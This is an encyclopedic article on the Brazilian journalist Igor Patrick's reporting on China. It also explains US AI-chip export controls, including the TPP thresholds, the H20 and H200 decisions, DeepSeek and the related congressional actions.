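# Igor Patrick's reporting on US–China AI competition and chip export controls

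## Igor Patrick's career and the chip rules he reported on

Igor Patrick is a Brazilian journalist who covers China's dealings with the United States and Latin America. He writes for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and has written on China for the Brazilian daily Folha de S.Paulo since 2020. He became an SCMP correspondent in Washington in 2023, while the US government was tightening its export controls on AI chips. Export controls are rules that bar the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require permission for it. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20, are processors suited to training or running AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls' stated aims are to restrict China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips and to preserve the American lead.

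The strongest evidence of how Patrick reports on the US–China rivalry comes from a book-length study of Chinese state media and an August 2025 SCMP article, both under his own name. Robert Delaney, the SCMP's North America bureau chief, also credited him with a December 2024 story on Paraguay's expulsion of a Chinese diplomat and with part of a March 2025 story on the search for alternatives to the dollar by the Brics, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil and China. None of these pieces is a Folha column, and none concerns chips or AI, so they are evidence of his methods and interests but not of any view on export controls.

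### From Beijing to Washington and Rio de Janeiro

Patrick's Wilson Center biography lists two master's degrees from Beijing, one in China studies from Peking University's Yenching Academy and one in global affairs from Tsinghua University's Schwarzman Scholars programme. In 2020 he began covering China weekly for Folha and co-founded Observa China, a think tank that studies the country from a Brazilian viewpoint. He later spent nearly a year as a fellow at the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, where he worked on the state-media study.

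The author's note in that study dates his Washington post to 2023 but gives no month. By August 2025 the SCMP was running his byline from Rio de Janeiro, and the Inter-American Dialogue, another Washington think tank, lists him there as the paper's Latin America correspondent. His time in Washington therefore overlapped with the Biden administration's later chip rules. It is less clear whether it extended into Donald Trump's second term, because Delaney's March 2025 credit does not place Patrick in either city.

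The headline of Patrick's short August 2025 article, *‘We’re blowing everyone away’*, quotes Trump, who was telling reporters that he was not worried about Latin American countries moving closer to China. As in any news report on this subject, it is important to distinguish the quoted official's view from the reporter's. Patrick reported the remark alongside a phone call that week between the Brazilian and Chinese presidents and the 50 per cent tariff that Washington had just announced on many Brazilian exports. A reader can infer that the region's behaviour does not quite match Trump's confidence, though Patrick does not write that.

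In the Inter-American Dialogue's 2026 interview, *Q&A with Igor Patrick*, he described US tariffs on Brazil as "an instrument of coercion" and argued that they push countries to hedge between the United States and China. He still considered the United States irreplaceable in finance, technology and security. Most of the interview is about rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. China refines close to 90 per cent of the world's supply, by Patrick's figures, and has used that position in the chip dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington dropped licence requirements on chip-design software in July 2025 after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

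### His study of Chinese state media

Patrick's *Hearts & Minds, Votes & Contracts* (Wilson Center, 2024) examines how China's state media reach Latin American audiences and how their methods affect local journalism. The research ran from November 2021 to October 2023 and covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, the region's five largest economies. Patrick interviewed journalists, academics, politicians and business people, and tracked followers and interactions on the social media pages of Chinese state reporters. He also obtained a 2016 contract between Xinhua, China's state news agency, and EBC, Brazil's public broadcaster.

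His central finding is that Chinese outlets gain credibility by publishing through local ones. They sign content-sharing agreements with established newspapers and broadcasters, or buy advertorials, which are advertisements written as news articles. Readers often cannot tell where the material comes from. The international editor of the Mexican newspaper Reforma told Patrick that its marketing department had signed a deal with the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. She had no control over the pages and no warning of when they would appear. In an interview with Colville (2024), in *Hearts and Minds*, Patrick said each page cost about 20,000 Mexican pesos (some US$1,227) and that the money apparently helped pay reporters' salaries.

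Under the Xinhua contract, by contrast, neither side paid for the other's news, either could edit the other's reports as long as it kept their intention, and both had to name the source. So concealment is not a standard term of these agreements. Where the label is missing, the local outlet may be as much to blame as the Chinese partner, which fits Patrick's advice that newsrooms adopt clear labels and keep editors in charge of what they publish.

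Patrick also described how the broadcasters CGTN and China Radio International turn bilingual reporters into local influencers, who mix posts about food and daily life with the official line on subjects such as Xinjiang. One of them, Luana Xing, was part of an operation aimed at Brazil and had 1.8 million Facebook followers. Patrick told Colville he could not tell how many were real, because Meta, which owns Facebook, does not let independent researchers search its data. He did not treat every such journalist as a fraud. The audience of another reporter, Olivia Yang, appeared to have grown organically, and he said the Chinese "have the right to have their own voice."

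It is harder to show that the agreements change what a newsroom reports. Patrick cited research by Pablo Morales and Paulo Menechelli that compared the China coverage of Grupo Band, a Brazilian broadcasting group, with that of its competitors between 2019 and 2021. Negative reports fell by 15.2 per cent after Band began its Chinese partnership. Band's director of journalism, Andre Basbaum, acknowledged an editorial shift but attributed it to the hostility of Jair Bolsonaro's government towards China. Band's competitors were covering the same government, which weakens that explanation somewhat, but Band could have reacted to Bolsonaro differently.

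Patrick worried more about stories that go unreported. He told Colville that newspapers that depend on Chinese payments would be less inclined to examine a troubled infrastructure project or a Chinese-run space facility in their own countries. He recommended disclosure, language training and exchanges for reporters, and he opposed censoring the Chinese outlets. He also criticized Folha, pointing out that in March 2024 it had run two pages of paid praise for Xi Jinping that looked like its ordinary content.

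### The SCMP and its owner

A similar question applies to Patrick's main employer, the SCMP. The Alibaba Group, a Chinese technology company, owns the newspaper, as its profile in the Small Wars Journal notes. Alibaba develops AI models, which requires advanced chips, so it has a direct interest in American export policy. Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that executives at leading American AI companies expected new competition from firms like Alibaba when Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

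As soon as Alibaba agreed to buy the SCMP in December 2015, critics worried that a company with so much at stake in Beijing would soften the paper's coverage of China. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, replied in a letter to readers that newsroom editors, not the company's board, would decide what the paper covered.

Outsiders have difficulty checking a promise like that because an owner's interests are most likely to affect what a newspaper leaves out, a point Patrick makes about Latin America. Any reader can find out who owns the SCMP, though, which makes its ownership different from a disguised advertisement. Patrick's August 2025 article does not discuss Alibaba's business, so it cannot settle whether the promise is kept. The conflict of interest would matter most in an SCMP article on chip sales, where it would be worth checking whether the article discloses the owner's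 stake and quotes people who favour the controls.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, and Steinfeld (2025) identifies it as the main body in charge of them. A company that wants to export a chip first compares it with the technical limits that BIS has published. If the chip crosses a limit and the customer is in a country that the control covers, the company must apply for a licence to export it, which BIS approves or refuses. For some destinations, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to.

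By June 2026, US regulators had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy them, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026).

BIS can also restrict exports according to the buyer. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence, because the US government believes they act, or might act, against its security or foreign policy interests. The 140 companies BIS added in December 2024 included Chinese-owned businesses in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Fortune (2024) reported. The list's weakness is that BIS must add each company by name. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company and chip designer, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor under its new owners, and the firm resumed working with American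 suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, beyond the reach of ordinary export rules. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. In 2020 BIS widened it to cover any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. A factory in Taiwan that used American machines to make chips for Huawei therefore came under US rules for those chips, even if they never passed through the United States.

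### A worked example: the H100 and the H20

The effect of a product-based control depends on what its limits measure. The Biden administration's first chip rule, in 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists Nvidia's A800 at 400 gigabytes a second, which put it below that limit. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that officials had assumed a special chip for China would take years to develop. He explained that Nvidia produced one quickly by blowing fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power intact.

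In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on "total processing performance", or TPP. The calculation is simple:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips usually run about twice as fast when bit length is halved, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score whichever format the manufacturer quotes. Under the rule, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. The speed gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, is excluded, although it doubles the speed in Nvidia's advertising. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800.

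Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity for the version of the H100 used in large servers. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, or 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. The H20, the version Nvidia cut down for China, is commonly reported to perform 296 trillion operations a second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, slightly less than half the limit.

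BIS added a performance density test to stop companies from avoiding the control by selling many small chips in place of a large one. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under the main control if its performance density is 5.92 or more. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres. The H20 is a modified H100 with fewer working cores, so it has the same area.

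| | H100 | H20 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 | – |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 4,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 5.92 (if TPP is at least 1,600) |

The rule also had a lower tier, with lighter restrictions on weaker chips. It began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 fell 32 points below the 2,400 TPP threshold and about 0.3 below the density threshold. Such narrow margins strongly suggest that the chip was designed to stay just under the limits.

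Neither test measures how quickly a chip can read from its memory. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes a second, roughly a fifth more than the H100's 3.35. This speed often matters more than arithmetic when a language model writes an answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives the H20 the same 20 per cent advantage in inference, which means running a model after its training. IFP was arguing for a ban on the H20, and its figure does not apply to training a large model from scratch, where the H100's much faster arithmetic matters more. In 2025 BIS closed this gap in the rules for a time by requiring Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 in China.

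## Reporting on the Biden administration's chip controls

Patrick's known work from the Biden years is about Chinese media and diplomacy. It includes no article on chips or AI published between October 2022, when the administration announced its first chip controls, and 20 January 2025, when Joe Biden left office. The archives of Folha and the SCMP may well contain one.

The likely outlet for such an article depends on its date. Wikipedia's *Draft:Igor Patrick*, which an editor declined in February 2025 for lack of independent sources, dates his Wilson Center fellowship to 2022–23. If that is right, the first controls appeared while he was a Folha columnist and a researcher, and someone else probably wrote any SCMP report on them. He moved to the SCMP in 2023, but it is unclear whether he did so before or after the second package appeared that October.

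The draft also describes his Washington beat as China's global strategy and its diplomacy with the United States and Latin America, which may be why none of his known work covers chips. The administration issued its third package of chip controls in December 2024, the same month as his Paraguay story.

### The first rules and their gaps

The Biden administration issued four main sets of chip rules, the later ones partly to fix problems with the earlier ones. Fortune (2022) reported that the October 2022 package barred sales to Chinese companies of chipmaking equipment and of advanced chips made with US equipment, but exempted some non-Chinese manufacturers, such as Samsung and SK Hynix. For processors, the equipment controls applied to factories working at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. These figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more transistors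 in the same area.

The rules also required US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Naura, a Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop work on research projects at once, according to an SCMP report cited by Fortune. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its US-based staff to halt all dealings with Chinese customers.

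Nvidia's A800 exposed one gap in the package, its reliance on connection speed. CSIS adds that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that customers could adjust later. Officials had also underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using many more of them. This wastes money and electricity, but a government or large company may be willing to pay.

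The October 2023 revision covered the A800, which performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Its total processing performance is therefore 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. BIS also required licences for shipments to more than 40 other countries from which it feared chips would reach China. It extended the requirement to firms headquartered in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

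By then the equipment controls looked weaker too. In September 2023 analysts found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. CSIS calls the phone the most dramatic demonstration that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical thresholds.

SMIC did not have ASML's best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government had never allowed their export to China. It could use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. These cannot draw such fine patterns in one pass, so the factory splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Every extra pass takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip, so costs rise and the yield, the share of chips that work, tends to fall. The phone showed that SMIC could make such a processor,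 but not how many it could make or at what price.

### Memory and maintenance

The December 2024 package targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented it as a way to impede China's military modernisation. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips, and they place the stack beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. Only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, produced it in quantity. BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack's area. A stack of HBM3, a type common in AI chips, moves up to 819 gigabytes a second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, which works out to about 7 gigabytes a second per square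 millimetre. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

The control did not apply to memory that a manufacturer had already attached to a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 in China, while a Chinese company designing a rival chip could not import the same memory separately. At least in the short run, this gave Chinese AI developers another reason to buy American chips.

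The equipment rules relied on cutting off maintenance as much as on blocking new sales. Chipmaking machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes the package as Washington's bet that, without this support, Chinese yields would fall to "critically low levels" and significantly slow the production of advanced chips.

The bet could succeed only if the other countries that make the machines also withheld their help. BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to their machines but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* names Japan and the Netherlands as the countries that this incentive was meant to reward. South Korea and Singapore had not adopted similar controls, so their exports needed US licences. Germany had also resisted, according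 to Rhodium Group, and risked losing its exemption later. Such a threat can persuade an ally to comply, but it also gives the ally's companies a reason to design machines without American parts.

### The AI Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The earlier packages were mainly about China, but this one set terms for chip sales worldwide. According to Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025), it was meant to stop China from gaining access through third countries. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes a wider ambition to set the export and security terms of the international AI market.

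The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained effectively barred. Most other countries received a national allowance of 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, the same unit BIS used for its performance limit. An H100 scores 15,832 points, so the allowance equalled about 49,900 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the allowance, and data-centre operators that met strict security conditions could apply to exceed it.

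The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The rule exempted models with published weights.

Brazil was in the capped group, so this package would have affected Patrick's readers at Folha most directly. A large Brazilian data-centre project would have drawn on the national allowance or needed special approval from Washington. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

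American companies had objected before the rule was published. Du and Liu (2025), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly, reported a warning from the software and cloud company Oracle that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. Oracle rents out computing power in many countries, so it had an obvious interest in fewer limits. Its figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that left sales to 18 of the richest chip-buying economies uncapped. It was more plausible that customers in the capped countries would look for a Chinese supplier, provided that Chinese companies had enough chips to export.

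### Did the controls slow China or hasten its self-reliance?

Du and Liu argued that three rounds of controls had failed to block China's chip and AI industries, and had turned "domestic substitution", the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese technology, into a firm consensus. Patrick later made a comparable argument about tariffs and hedging, but he did not extend it to chips.

The Caixin argument is economically plausible. A Chinese chipmaker with free access to the best foreign machines has little reason to risk its production on an untested local one. The local toolmaker therefore has few customers, and without them it cannot find and fix the faults in its product. An export ban gives it those customers and the chance to improve. Companies that had been content with imports also learn that their supply could end at any time, and a later American concession does not easily undo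 that lesson.

Later reporting partly supports this. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) described a Chinese industry hurrying to overcome a Western "choke hold" when Trump already appeared ready to loosen the restrictions. Brookings reported that by June 2026 Beijing was holding up sales that Washington had approved. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reported on research that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

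However, the controls cannot have created China's ambition. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing issued its national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the first Biden package. Some of the progress since 2022 would have happened anyway, and counting new Chinese machines or chips cannot show how much of it the controls caused.

The best evidence that the controls slowed China is how few AI chips Huawei could make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Analysts had estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20 chips in China in 2024. Kessler was defending his agency's policy, but his estimate fits what engineers would expect of a factory that must print each layer several times. Some of Huawei's AI chips also contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, which Huawei had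 obtained through an intermediary despite the controls. Huawei would have had little reason to take that risk if it had ample supply at home.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. China can replace foreign suppliers at many stages of production and still make too few advanced chips, because a single weak stage, such as printing or memory, limits the output of the whole chain. *Chips, poder e barganha* (Pinheiro, 2026), a Brazilian study of the dispute from 2010 to 2025, concludes that American pressure gained time but led China to replace some foreign suppliers. That conclusion fits the evidence better than either side's claim alone. It also means that the controls were most useful while China could not make enough chips of its own, and that they become less useful as its factories catch up.

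## Reporting on DeepSeek, Congress and Trump's chip policy

Patrick has only one known article on chips or AI since Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. *US must boost AI funding to vie with China* describes what analysts told a House subcommittee about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost AI model had alarmed Washington that winter. He may have written others, but none is known about a particular bill or the administration's decisions on Nvidia's chips.

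The Washington Times (2025) covered the same hearing on 8 April 2025. Patrick has the sole byline on his article, which carries a Washington dateline, so he was still working in Washington eleven weeks into Trump's second term.

### The DeepSeek hearing

On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. By 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in the United States, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and Nvidia had lost more than US$600 billion in market value in a single day. Investors feared that developers who could train good models so cheaply would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

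Some in Congress at first doubted DeepSeek's claims about its model. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking whether the model was as powerful as the company claimed. Warner also wanted to stop China from obtaining the most advanced American models.

By April the witnesses largely took DeepSeek's abilities for granted. Patrick opened with their conclusion that export controls alone would not keep America in the lead and that Washington had to spend more on AI. He also reported their warning that China's ability to build advanced systems "at a fraction of the cost" could soon shift the balance of technological and economic power. He first quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, who accepted that the controls had had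 some effect but said they "do not solve the underlying problem".

R Street generally argues for limited government, so the call for more public money probably came mainly from others at the hearing. One of them was Tim Fist of IFP, the think tank that later argued for a ban on the H20. In his written testimony, he asked Congress to expand a National Science Foundation (NSF) open-source software security programme to cover problems specific to open-source AI. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said that the Trump administration had fired thousands of government staff in critical technology roles and that other countries, including China, were recruiting them.

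The administration did not take the advice on funding, at least for science as a whole. That spring it proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, although it said it would protect AI research. Congress rejected most of the cut.

### What DeepSeek's low cost proved

The phrase "a fraction of the cost" rests largely on one calculation, which DeepSeek published in its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company counted 2.788 million hours of chip time for V3's training and assumed a rental price of US$2 an hour:

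2.788 million hours × US$2 = US$5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the final training run. It excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and it used the price of renting chips rather than the cost of buying and housing thousands of them. American companies' spending figures often include all of these costs, so a direct comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. The model was still cheap to train for its quality, and the report explained in detail how the engineers had done it.

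The chips matter more for the argument about export controls. DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections, made for China, just as the A800 was a version of the A100. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 there until the October 2023 revision of the rules. At the same hearing where he described Nvidia's blown fuses, Allen attributed both chips to a flaw in the first rules. By his account, DeepSeek's success shows what happens when a control has a gap, and is little evidence of how a tighter one would have worked.

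DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower connections. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, leaving about 15 per cent fewer for the model's own arithmetic. Any developer training a model of this size would lose some capacity this way, so the export controls did not cause all of the loss. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

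Thierer's remark is compatible with all this. Few supporters of tighter controls believe the controls are enough by themselves, and Allen or Fist could have accepted the headline of Patrick's article without changing their view of chip sales. The debate in Washington over the following year was about whether to tighten or relax the controls, and saying that they are insufficient does not settle it.

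Fist testified that DeepSeek caught Washington "off guard" even though the company had published its research and its reliance on American chips was known. Officials then had to rely on the company's own account of what its model could do. The government has since begun running its own tests. By December 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to a story in the South China Morning Post's *US Commerce Department* news feed.

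### The House Select Committee's allegations

Eight days after the hearing, the House Select Committee on China published a much harsher report on DeepSeek. The House set up the committee in 2023 to investigate competition with the Chinese Communist Party and recommend policy. In the report, the committee called the chatbot the party's "latest tool for spying, stealing, and subverting" US export controls, according to Tech Policy Press. There is no known signed article by Patrick on the report. The evidence supports some of the report's charges much better than others.

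The charge of censorship is the strongest. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* notes reports that China's internet regulator tests models for "core socialist values", and that Chinese models restrict what they write about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Anyone can check for these restrictions by asking DeepSeek's chatbot about such subjects.

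DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Chinese officials could therefore gain access to the data, but this does not establish that they have. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, implied that they had when he said in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data "straight into the hands of the CCP". The risk also depends on how people use the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a company can run the model on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

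"Stealing" refers mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT, against its terms of use. The Congressional Research Service reported that other experts considered the claim difficult to prove. DeepSeek later wrote, in a September 2025 Nature article, that its training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected them on purpose. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the finished model whether the copying was deliberate.

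The charge about chips is harder to assess because it mixes legal and illegal sales. The American law firm Mintz (2025) summarised the committee's concern as DeepSeek's use of export-controlled Nvidia chips. Yet the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later cited the same report as showing that the H20 had been instrumental in producing R1. Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, so if Moolenaar was right, R1 owed part of its success to a chip that Washington had chosen to allow.

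Concerned about smuggling, the committee pressed Nvidia about sales through other Asian countries. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products sold through Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, "not to China" (Claims Journal, *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*, 2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. In June an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had gained access to large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips and had helped China's military. This accusation was more serious, but the only public support for it was the official's word.

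### Bills against Chinese AI

Lawmakers had begun proposing bans before the committee reported. In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a bill to remove DeepSeek from government devices. PBS reported that the bill would also cover any AI application from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, with exceptions for national security and research. A week earlier Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had introduced a much broader bill to bar all trade in AI technology with China.

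The SCMP covered a third proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, in June 2025. The story is close to Patrick's subject, but the reprint in Malaysia's The Star, *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025), has no byline, so there is no basis for crediting him with it. The reprint also wrongly dates the Senate's broader bill on Chinese AI to the previous month, although PBS had described Hawley's proposal in February.

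Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sponsored the June bill in the House, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the Senate. The bill would require the government to publish a list of AI models developed by "foreign adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to update it every 180 days. Federal agencies could not buy or use a listed model unless the agency's head approved an exemption, for example for research, and notified Congress and the White House budget office in writing.

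Moolenaar argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't innovate – it steals, scales and subverts". Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations of theft "nothing but slander and smears" and accused Congress of using national security to politicise trade. Neither statement bears much on what the bill would do. A ban on federal use is a reasonable precaution against leaks of government data even if DeepSeek never stole anything, but it would not stop a Chinese company from buying chips or copying a model. Congress adopted a narrower ban in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek off its systems.

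### Trump's changing rules on chip sales

The administration first tightened the rules and then relaxed them. The main steps were:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to export the H20 to China |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the repeal of the AI Diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Washington reverses course and agrees to license H20 sales |
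| 11 August 2025 | Trump confirms that Nvidia and AMD will pay the government 15 per cent of their China sales |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS puts the H200 decision into its licensing rules |
| 16 November 2026 | A new rule deals with data centres overseas |

The H20 restriction came the day after the hearing that Patrick covered, and Nvidia expected it to cost US$5.5 billion. S&P Global reported that even after the July reversal, Nvidia told Chinese customers it had few H20s to sell and could not quickly make more, because the April restriction had left it without enough production capacity at TSMC.

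Moolenaar objected to the reversal within days. He argued in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, especially in memory. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the August deal suggested "political whim" was deciding what companies could sell, rather than any calculation about China's military power. A government has no good reason to sell permission to export a chip it believes is dangerous, and no security reason to require a licence for one it believes is harmless.

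The payments also raised a legal problem, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration used an import duty instead. The January rule required the chips, which are made in Taiwan, to be tested in the United States before going on to China, so they would incur a 25 per cent tariff on entering the country.

The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on that measure and fall within a limit on memory speed. It also capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half the amount the company sold in the United States.

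Trump argued that sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. House members feared that the H200 would instead strengthen China's AI industry, particularly if BIS did not enforce the licensing conditions strictly, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that Washington had not settled what the controls were supposed to achieve or how to measure their success. Without an agreed goal or measure, the two sides can judge the same sale differently.

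Beijing had as much influence as Washington over Nvidia's chip sales in China. It opened a security investigation into the H20 that amounted to an import ban, and later kept out the H200, the South China Morning Post reported. By late February 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China. In April, DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips. Six days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called that outcome "horrible" for the United States. This gives some support to the argument in Patrick's article, because once Beijing prefers domestic chips, American decisions about what to sell have less effect and the pace of American research matters more.

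An SCMP editorial in January 2026 called China's caution about the H200 "only prudent". This did not serve the most obvious commercial interest of the paper's owner, Alibaba, which was a likely customer for the chip. But the editorial agreed with Beijing, which is closer to what critics feared when Alibaba bought the paper. Still, an editorial is a poor guide to how the paper's reporters work.

Other SCMP reporters covered these decisions. Xinmei Shen wrote the story on the H200's approval, and Khushboo Razdan and Bochen Han wrote the one on a House bill to restrict such sales. Patrick was in Rio by August 2025, which may explain why his byline isn't on these stories.

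The data centre policies were closer to his new beat. When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion rule, it complained that the rule had treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Brazil was one of them. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also covers Brazil, but he has no known signed article about it.
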